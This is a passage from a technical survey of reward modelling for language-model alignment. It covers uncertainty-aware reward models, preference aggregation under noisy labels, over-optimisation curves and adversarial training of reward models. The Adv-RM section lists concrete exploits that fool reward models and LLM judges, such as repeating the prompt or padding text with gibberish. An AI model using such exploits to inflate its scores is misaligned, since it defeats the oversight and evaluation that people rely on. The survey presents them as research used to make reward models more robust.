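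The published ablations don't separate the effect of the learned curve from that of the random start. Varying σ between 1.5 and 4.0 and β between 0.01 and 0.5 mostly traded chat performance against performance in the other categories. More noise (higher σ) helped chat, while β above about 0.2 hurt safety and hard chat. Lochab and Zhang tested filtering only in reinforcement learning. They did not report a version that always starts from the base reward, or one that finds the curve's highest point on a grid. Either would separate the two effects.

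### Reinforcement learning against the refined reward

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which had also supplied the preference labels.

With EBRM, the gold reward peaked higher than with the base model or any of the ensembles and started to fall later, so EBRM delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. The advantage was largest with a weak KL penalty and shrank when the penalty's weight was 0.1. EBRM still performed reasonably when trained on all the pairs, and filtering out the misordered ones improved the gold reward mainly when the penalty was weak.

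This is the paper's most practically relevant result because it concerns text that the policy produced by optimizing for high rewards. Its cause is uncertain for the same reasons as before. If EBRM compresses very high rewards, the policy gains less from those responses, much as it would under a stronger KL penalty on them. A run with the base model's rewards clipped or squashed would show how much of the delay comes from compression alone.

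### Other ways to predict a reward distribution

No independent replication of EBRM seems to have been published, but several other methods also predict a distribution or a range for each reward. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of a Gaussian reward model can represent ambiguity in the human data, while the distribution that a Bayesian reward model learns over its own weights represents uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge. EBRM's variance doesn't fit clearly into either category, because so much of it comes from noise that the developer chose.

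*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) fits a reward distribution for each response directly to the preference data by maximum likelihood. Disagreement among annotators can therefore affect the distribution's width, unlike when the targets are another model's point estimates. The paper measures a response's uncertainty by how much reward distributions overlap, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning, and reports less over-optimisation and a better final policy.

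*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several quantiles of the reward. It uses the median as the reward and the width of an interval as the uncertainty, which then adjusts policy training. It sets the interval's width using separate calibration data, so that the interval contains the target as often as intended. This guarantee requires new responses to resemble the calibration data, but the policy's responses become less like that data during training.

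Both methods avoid the normalising constant by choosing a form of distribution that doesn't need one. Mixtures of Gaussians would also avoid it, and they can have several peaks. Another option is to keep a free-form energy and learn the constant. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) does this in one-dimensional regression, using a second network to estimate the constant for each input. For a single reward, EBRM's free-form energy would have to beat these simpler options to justify its extra complexity, and Lochab and Zhang did not compare it with them.

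*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate uncertainty, requires upper and lower bounds on each reward and checks whether the resulting preference probabilities are calibrated. EBRM's evaluation covers accuracy and the shapes of the model's curves over reward values, but it doesn't test whether the model makes more mistakes on responses with wider curves.

EBRM also discards the width when it returns a reward, because it reports only the peak. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for using the whole distribution to derive one effective reward for KL-regularised training. In one standard cautious version, an adversary may change the reward distribution but pays τ times the KL divergence from the original. The effective reward is then

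−τ log ∫ p(r|x,y) exp(−r/τ) dr,

which for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s² equals μ − s²/(2τ). With τ = 1, a response with EBRM's average variance for chat would lose 1.57, and one with its average for hard chat would lose 0.59. Under EBRM's own rule, two responses with the same peak get the same reward, however wide their curves are.

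## Orderings learned from noisy and conflicting preferences

Pairwise and ranking losses recover the right rewards when people choose as the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model predicts. But real annotators make mistakes, contradict themselves and disagree with one another. Training then produces rewards that are a compromise between conflicting preferences, and how reliably they order responses depends on the kind of disagreement.

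### Cycles and win rates

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) rewrites the expected pairwise loss as a constant plus the average KL divergence from people's actual choice probabilities to the model's, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it.

Even when no reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities, the fitted rewards can still reproduce each response's average win rate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that they do so, apart from a correction for the ridge penalty, when annotators compare every pair equally often. The fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

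Preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. The loss is then 0.693 per comparison, while a model that stored the three choice probabilities separately would have a loss of 0.637.

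Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each response is ranked first, second and third equally often, so the Plackett–Luce likelihood and the one-from-a-list losses also give all three equal rewards.

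The tie depends on balanced data. If annotators compare A with B four times as often as they compare either of the other pairs, the fit puts A 0.45 above B, with C halfway between. That order contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify data in which cycles can't occur. If the preferred responses come from a distribution p₊ and the rejected ones independently from p₋, the Bradley–Terry model always fits, with reward log(p₊/p₋). Noise-contrastive estimation learns this log-ratio, so a cycle never appears in its training data. But when the observed responses are winners of comparisons, averaging over their opponents has already hidden any cycle.

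### Majorities and averages

Suppose 60% of annotators favour A by 2 units of reward and 40% favour B by 6. A wins 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 53% of comparisons, so the pairwise fit gives A a reward 0.12 higher than B's, even though B's average reward across annotators is 1.2 higher. Raising the minority's preference from 6 units to 60 barely changes A's win rate, because those annotators already choose B almost every time.

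A population in which everyone favours A by 0.12 would produce the same comparisons. No loss can distinguish the two populations from anonymous choices between A and B, so none can recover the average reward in both. Procaccia and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO has the same problem and that its policy also follows the Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) instead bounds how far the average utility can fall short of the best available.

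*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, for linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, the pairwise fit weights each annotator by the variance of their choices. As a result, someone who chooses almost at random counts for more than someone with firm views.

One proposal replaces the logistic loss with one that counts misordered pairs. If annotators' deviations from the average reward are symmetric, the majority prefers whichever response has the higher average reward, so the new loss recovers the right order. It doesn't help in the 60/40 example, where the deviations aren't symmetric and the majority picks A even though B has the higher average reward.

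Counting misordered pairs does help with responses that divide people evenly. Suppose the toy case's rewards for A, B and C (0, 1 and 2) are averages over two equal groups. The groups agree about A and B, but one gives C a reward of 8 and the other gives it −4. C then beats B 50.3% of the time and A 50.9% of the time, while B beats A 73.1% of the time. The pairwise fit puts B about 0.3 above C because B has the better average win rate. Counting misordered pairs puts C first, which matches the order of the average rewards, but distinguishing 50.3% from 50% takes about 120,000 comparisons of B with C.

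Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8% of pairs, and the angle between the estimated and true preference vectors fell from 63° to 41°. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data.

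### Wrong labels

Random labeling errors do less damage. If each label flips with probability 0.2, a response that would otherwise win with probability p wins with probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

| True reward gap | Better response wins | With 20% of labels flipped | Gap implied by the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.772 | 1.22 |
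| 5 | 0.993 | 0.796 | 1.36 |

The reward gaps shrink, and none can exceed log 4 = 1.39. The flipped choices no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since two successive gaps of 0.57 don't add up to the combined gap of 0.99. But a better response still has a higher average win rate, so the order stays the same if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

With sparse comparisons, the fitted rewards may not preserve the true ordering. Suppose W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 0, 3, 1.6 and 0.2, and annotators compare only neighbours in this list. The fitted reward rises by 1.22 from W to X, then falls by 0.76 from X to Y and again from Y to Z, so Z ends up 0.30 below W although its true reward is higher.

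A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the choice probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did, and recover the true reward gaps. The noise that EBRM adds to its positives differs from annotator error because it perturbs a model's reward instead of an annotator's choice. Systematic annotation errors are more harmful than random flips. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer whatever its quality, the learned order will favour longer answers.

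### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order. They call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent if, for any two prompt–response pairs,

[r̂(x₁,y₁) − r̂(x₂,y₂)] [r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂)] > 0.

Best-of-n sampling only requires the learned reward to be an increasing transformation of the true one. Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues measure how often the learned order agrees with annotators. They assume that an annotator's chance of ordering a pair correctly starts at one half and rises with the gap between the true rewards. Under this assumption, with unlimited data, the order that agrees with annotators most often is the true order.

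Their formal guarantee is much weaker. For instance, if a model agrees with 99.75% of annotations, the share of pairs it orders correctly is guaranteed to be at least 75% minus the share on which annotators are right less than about 97% of the time. If one label in five is wrong at random, no model can agree with more than 80% of new annotations, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Sun and colleagues propose a way to learn an order that, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, ignores how responses were paired. It labels each winning response 1 and each losing response 0, trains an ordinary classifier on single responses, and uses the classifier's logit as the reward. With enough data, the logit is log[w/(1 − w)], where w is the response's average chance of winning. The method is binary noise-contrastive estimation with the losing responses as noise.

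In the toy case, with opponents drawn from π_ref and A set to zero, the logits are 0.87 for B, 1.75 for C and −0.90 for D, compared with true rewards of 1, 2 and −1. The order is correct and the gaps are only slightly too small. The order can be wrong for responses to different prompts, because a mediocre answer often wins if the other answers to its prompt are poor. Order consistency also covers pairs of responses to different prompts, so the classifier satisfies it in general only if annotators compare those pairs too.

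### What 12,000 setups found

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs. They paired each of six language models (three open models, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) with two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They also varied the method of sampling responses, the label noise, the number of annotations and the random seed. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels, with errors added. The learned reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings, and they were tested on picking the best of 500 responses.

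The classifiers outperformed the Bradley–Terry model at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations, and their performance fell less as label errors rose towards 38%. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. One plausible reason is that the classifier discards the opponent's identity, which is more informative when the labels are clean.

Comparing responses to different prompts also improved results, mainly when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Sun and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the reward distribution, mixing prompts widens the typical reward gap between compared responses, which makes correct labels more likely. In their simulation, the annotator finds it no harder to compare answers to different questions than answers to the same question. People may find it much harder, for example when judging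 whether a good poem is better than a good piece of tax advice.

Best-of-500 sampling tests only how a reward model orders responses within a prompt. An increasing transformation of the reward can change the result of KL-regularised training, although Sun and colleagues say that such transformations don't affect the result of optimisation. Cubing the toy case's rewards gives 0, 1, 8 and −1, which preserves their order. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the cubed rewards gives C a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.454 for the original rewards. That policy scores 0.12 on the objective J under the true rewards, while the untrained reference policy scores 0.55.

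Label noise keeps the policy closer to π_ref than intended. Changing β can't fully correct this, because noise compresses large reward gaps more than small ones.

### Telling opposed groups apart

If annotators differ, a developer may want to recover the range of preferences instead of a single compromise. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one binary comparison per annotator isn't enough to recover that range, however many annotators take part. The paper assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If half the population has weights v and the other half −v, each option in every comparison has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever v is.

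Suppose half the annotators give short, medium and long answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Comparisons between any two lengths split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when annotators choose one answer from all three, the divided population picks short, medium and long answers 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, while an indifferent population picks each a third of the time.

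Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, under certain conditions, the full distribution of preferences can be identified from one choice among three or more responses, without a complete ranking.

- Rewards are linear in known features, and each annotator chooses by a softmax over their own rewards.
- The features of the responses vary freely over a region that includes zero.
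- Annotators' preferences are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- Very strong preferences are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

Binary comparisons can also work if each annotator makes many of them and the developer records who made which. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so it would be very large for a realistic reward model.

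Identification doesn't help a developer who still fits a single reward. A softmax model fitted to the three-way choices above scores short and long answers about 1.3 units higher than medium ones, although all three have the same average reward. To use the extra information, Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and training a separate DPO policy for each group.

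The test used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per annotator. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Separate policies, choices from two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
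| Separate policies, choices from three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate policies, groups known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choosing from three options helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed less than a third of the gap to training with known groups. It made results slightly worse for the third personality. The theorem assumes unlimited annotators and does not establish how many a practical method needs.

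Annotators may also split evenly because they saw a tie but the form did not let them report one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far binary data can separate such ties from lasting differences between people.

### Near-duplicate responses

When people choose from more than two responses, the softmax assumes that the odds between any two don't depend on what else is on the list. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how near-duplicate responses violate it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer, which is listed in two wordings, and 40% prefer another, which is listed once. If the 60% split evenly between the two wordings, the less popular answer gets a higher fitted reward than either wording, by log(4/3) = 0.29. With one wording of each answer, the more popular answer's reward would be higher by log(6/4)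 = 0.41.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward model built on a small PaLM 2 language model. Each list had one GPT-3.5 response and either one or three GPT-4 responses to the same question. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of test choices when trained on pairs, but fewer than half when trained on lists of four, because the annotators' choices of GPT-4 were divided among three responses.

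The Plackett–Luce likelihood avoids this mistake, since people who like the popular answer rank both wordings above the other answer. In the 60/40 example, it puts the popular answer ahead by 0.69. But it errs in the other direction when there are many duplicates. If the list contains four wordings of the answer that 40% prefer and one of the answer that 60% prefer, the duplicated answer comes out slightly ahead.

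Duplicates change average win rates in pairwise training, even though there is no vote for them to split. Adding a near-copy of C to the earlier cycle gives B another option it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. The three-way tie becomes B first and A last, about a third of a unit apart, although A still beats B two times in three. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related reversal in a simulation, where adding a third option moved nearly all of a trained policy's probability from one of the original options to the other.

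If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, adding a duplicate response does not change the learned ordering. But preferences seldom fit the model that well, and near-duplicates are common because a language model's samples cluster around a few ideas and styles (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

Procaccia and colleagues correct the pairwise fit by weighting each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response. C and its copy then share one weight, which restores the tie. They tested the method on descriptions of Paris, with simulated annotators who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic that the ordinary fit ranked highest from romance to art, while the weighted fit stayed roughly the same. They built the example to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs.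 The weights also depend on the chosen embedding and on how the response space is defined.

Contrastive objectives also have the split-vote problem when the observed response is someone's favourite from a list. EPA with several rejected responses has this form. The infinite preference model behind it is the extreme case, because its list contains every wording of every answer. InfoNCA with ratings avoids the problem because two wordings with the same rating get the same target.

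Ranking noise-contrastive estimation is safe if the noise divides each answer among its wordings in the same proportions as the data. Suppose the more popular answer has two wordings, each making up 30% of observed responses, and the other answer has one wording, making up 40%. If π_ref produces these texts with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%, the log-ratios of data to noise are 0.18, 0.18 and −0.22, so the more popular answer ranks first. If the noise instead gives each text a probability of one third, the less popular answer ranks first.

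Methods that use log π_θ as the reward, without dividing by π_ref, can favour the less popular answer even when they learn from pairwise comparisons. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an answer that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. Matching these preferences makes each wording of the first answer 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second, so the policy gives the more popular answer only 15/115 ≈ 13% of the time. They expect such methods to favour long answers, which have more possible wordings than short ones.

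## Energies on responses unlike the training data

Noisy and conflicting labels distort the order of responses that annotators have compared. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning add another problem because they search for low energy wherever it occurs, and so find responses whose energy is mistakenly low. A few such errors can ruin a policy even if the reward model orders almost every familiar pair correctly.

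In the toy case, suppose again that the learned rewards are right for A, B and C, but that D gets a reward of 5 instead of −1. Best-of-n sampling from π_ref then gives these averages.

| n | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 2.84 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 3.65 | 0.29 |
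| 64 | 0.96 | 4.89 | −0.89 |

Up to n = 4, a larger sample helps because it is more likely to contain C. Beyond that, a larger sample mainly raises the chance of including D. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell that larger samples have stopped helping.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. The gain in gold reward followed

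R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. By these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

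If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high learned reward would still raise the gold reward, though part of the gain in learned reward would be noise. Because the gold reward falls instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or there is another kind of error. Large errors where the learned reward is highest, like the one at D, would produce the fall.

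Reward models reached higher gold rewards when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. One would expect this if the difficulty lies in responses that the data don't cover.

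A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold model and the smaller models came from the same GPT-3 family, so the experiment can't reveal mistakes the models share.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the KL divergence as a budget and studies how large it should be for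 a given number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for that relationship.

Since 2022, changes to the reward model have mostly delayed the point in training where response quality starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. EBRM delayed this point in PPO training, and ensembles of reward models slow the decline but don't prevent it.

### Where each objective reaches

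Training objectives differ in which unfamiliar responses they can correct.

| Objective | Energies that training adjusts directly | What corrects a mistake at D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and rankings | Responses that annotators compared | A comparison that includes D |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Observed responses and draws from the noise | A draw of D from the noise |
| Full likelihood | Observed responses and those the model makes probable | A sample of D from the model |
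| Contrastive divergence | Observed responses and the ends of the chains | A chain that reaches D |
| Score matching | Slopes at the observed responses | Nothing, unless the data extend to D |

Unlike pairwise losses, noise-contrastive losses constrain r(D) even if nobody compared D, but only as often as the noise produces D. If the mistaken reward is 50 instead of 5, the average ranking step on r(D) with one negative from π_ref grows only from 0.048η to 0.050η, because D is still the negative in just 5% of lists. The full likelihood step grows from 0.746η to 0.992η. Sampling from the model concentrates the correction on responses whose rewards are mistakenly high, which is why contrastive divergence with long chains, or with a policy as the sampler, is attractive despite the computation it requires.

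In noise-contrastive estimation, coverage also conflicts with efficiency. The noise must resemble the data to avoid the density-chasm problem, but such noise, like MC-PO's fixed lists of candidates, seldom includes the strange texts that a policy may produce.

### One negative at D

A single negative is enough to remove a false energy minimum. When the comparisons fix A, B and C at their true rewards, one additional list with C as the observed response and D as the negative adds the term −log σ(2 − r(D)) to the loss.

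| r(D) | New term in the loss | Probability of D under the implied distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.05 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.132 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| −5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The loss did not depend on r(D) before, but now it falls as r(D) falls. If the other rewards stay fixed, four gradient steps of size 1 take r(D) from 5 to 1.8 and D's probability from 75% to 11%. After ten steps, r(D) is 0.17 and the probability is 2.4%. Nothing in this one list stops r(D) from falling further, which does little harm here because D is a bad response.

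If we add a fifth response, F, that π_ref produces once in a million attempts, negatives drawn from π_ref will almost never include it. But a learned reward that is slightly too high is enough to make F dominate the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, F takes half of that policy's probability if its learned reward is 3.2, only 1.2 above C's. As F becomes rarer, the number of draws needed to find it grows in proportion to 1/π_ref(F), but the reward it needs to dominate grows only with log(1/π_ref(F)). Best-of-n sampling can return F only if it draws F, but reinforcement learning can move towards F gradually if the responses on the way also earn high rewards.

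There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to include as negatives. But because the network's parameters are shared, correcting the energy of one text also adjusts the energies of texts with similar internal representations. The negatives therefore only have to cover the kinds of mistakes, which is far more feasible.

### Negatives from an adversary

Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), trains a policy to search for those kinds of mistakes.

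1. Take the reward model under attack, r₁, and a second reward model, r₂.
2. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise r₁ − λr₂, with λ well above 1, while keeping r₁ above the initial policy's average for the prompt.
3. Keep the responses on which the two models differ far more than they do on ordinary responses.
4. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an above-average response from the initial policy.
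5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

The second reward model matters a lot. In a synthetic test, a response counted as a strict success if its learned reward was above average and its gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM produced such responses for 93% of the training prompts. Training an ordinary policy far past its best point produced them for only 3%, because the policy's responses were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight, Adv-RM's success rate fell to 16%, and without the threshold on r₁ it fell to zero.

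They also attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher but human annotators preferred the alternative. Annotators judged about 50 pairs per method.

| Reward model | Adv-RM succeeded (%) | Over-optimised policy succeeded (%) | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 20 | High reward for repeating the prompt |
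| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 24 | High reward despite gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 18 | High reward for text without punctuation |

The attacks on Llama-Nemotron succeeded only 24% of the time when a 405-billion-parameter Llama model judged them. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text may also fool language-model judges, which is a reason to be cautious about win rates from such judges.

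Adding the adversarial pairs made policy training more stable. With real preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic experiments, the peak gold reward was only slightly higher, and the main gain was that the reward declined later and more gradually. These improvements barely showed in RewardBench accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

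One baseline, RRM, adds comparisons with randomly chosen responses to other prompts, much like EPA's weak negatives. RRM did well, but training with Adv-RM was considerably more stable. Both methods use the ordinary pairwise loss and differ in the extra pairs, so this is the most direct evidence here that the choice of negatives affects behaviour on unfamiliar responses.

Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the pairs. They stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded, but a different attack might still work. The method also misses any mistake that both reward models make, and it takes three times as much computation as ordinary training (672 GPU-hours instead of 224).

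Another way to handle unfamiliar text is to tie its reward to that of a familiar response. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give similar rewards to a response and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on altered inputs from RewardBench's hard chat category, including alterations quite unlike paraphrasing. Policies aligned with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with a standard one. The benefit disappeared on safety prompts, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples, as *reWordBench* notes.

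### Keeping the rewards centred on zero

A developer can also leave the data alone and change the loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (not the group behind EPA), begin with how the pairwise loss widens reward gaps. The reward is the product of a final weight vector w and the representation h(x,y), so

r(x,y) = ‖w‖ ‖h(x,y)‖ cos ψ,

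where ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments ‖w‖ stayed near its initial value of 1, while the distance between the representations of chosen and rejected responses kept growing and varied more and more. They argue that this growing spread makes rewards unreliable on new text.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the pairwise loss. For a batch of n pairs it is

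λ [ (1/2n) Σᵢ ( r(xᵢ,y_w) + r(xᵢ,y_l) ) ]².

The paper's explanation is that the penalty pushes hardest on extreme rewards, because its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's reward. That is the gradient of the average squared reward, but the formula above squares the average reward, so its gradient is the same for every response in the batch. For example, a pair with rewards of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty under the formula, but would incur a large one under the average squared reward.

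The printed formula can still restrain the per-prompt constant that pairwise maximum likelihood leaves free. Averaged over random batches of n pairs, the bracket's square equals μ² + v/n, where μ and v are the mean and variance of the pairs' midpoints. Minimizing it therefore pulls the midpoints towards zero without affecting the gaps within pairs.

Jiwoo Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, labelled by a gold reward model, and tested them on new prompts, on responses from four new language models, and on both together. For one standard model, the rank correlation with the gold reward was 0.705 on new prompts with familiar response models and 0.587 when the response models were also new. Models trained with BSR agreed best with the gold reward in all these settings, and their lead over models trained with the standard loss grew with model size.

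They also compared three other losses. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two rewards once it reaches a set size, sometimes beat the standard loss on unfamiliar response models. Dividing the gap by the size of the two rewards did worse everywhere. Adding −log σ(r(x,y_w)) − log σ(−r(x,y_l)) also did worse everywhere, although this term is essentially the classification loss that did well in the 12,000 runs of Sun and colleagues. Those runs used small models on fixed embeddings, whereas here the whole network was trainable, so classification may help only when the embeddings are fixed. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) addresses the related problem that pairs with distant representations produce larger updates, and proposes a normalised pairwise loss called NormBT.

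RM-Bench varies the style of responses separately from their correctness. In its hard pairs the worse response has the more polished style, and in its easy pairs the better one does. BSR raised accuracy on one kind of pair and lowered it on the other.

| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
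| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy didn't change. The pattern suggests that BSR made the reward model rely less on style, which is useful if a policy would otherwise exploit style.

The reinforcement learning results fit this reading. With the standard reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote responses averaging 2,180 in length and had a length-controlled win rate of 8.41% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With BSR, the average length fell to 1,337 and the win rate was 9.02%. The abstract's "7% increase" is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts. In a separate run with a gold reward, the policy trained with BSR kept improving, while the other policy levelled off in the second half of training.

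*BaseReward* (2025) offers less encouraging evidence. It tested a similar penalty, on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, for reward models that handle images as well as text, but left regularisation out of its default recipe.

### Implicit and explicit rewards on new text

DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model generalise differently, even when they start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The table gives the percentage of pairs they ordered correctly.

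| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit rewards held up better than implicit rewards when the wording changed, though explicit models still lost almost nine points on paraphrases and translations. Implicit rewards did better when chat-trained models were applied to mathematics and code.

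A smaller experiment isolates the effect. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses always expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the order.

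The explanation lies in what a training step changes. With fixed representations, wording affects an explicit reward only through the representation of the whole response. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose every response is one token long, with probability proportional to exp(u_y · h(x)), where u_y is the token's own vector. For a comparison,

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = (u_{y_w} − u_{y_l}) · h(x),

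so a gradient step changes only the vectors of the two tokens compared. The difference between the implicit rewards of two tokens that never appeared in training stays at zero, and the model can do no better than guess. Razin and colleagues prove this for any representations.

In longer responses, several near-synonyms can also fit the same position in a sentence. Raising the probability of one wording leaves less for the others, which explains how the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response can decrease. Normalising by construction makes Z easy to compute, but here it also hinders generalisation.

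A popular alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which may be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit one, but the same model generated no correct routes. Their proofs assume fixed representations, and the result on unseen tokens also assumes one-token responses. They still found the predicted weakness in experiments that trained all the parameters on responses of ordinary length.

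### Can the energy flag an unfamiliar input?

If a reward model could recognise unfamiliar text, a developer could discard its reward there. For image classifiers, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed doing this with an energy. A classifier gives each possible label k a number f_k(x), and the free energy of the input is

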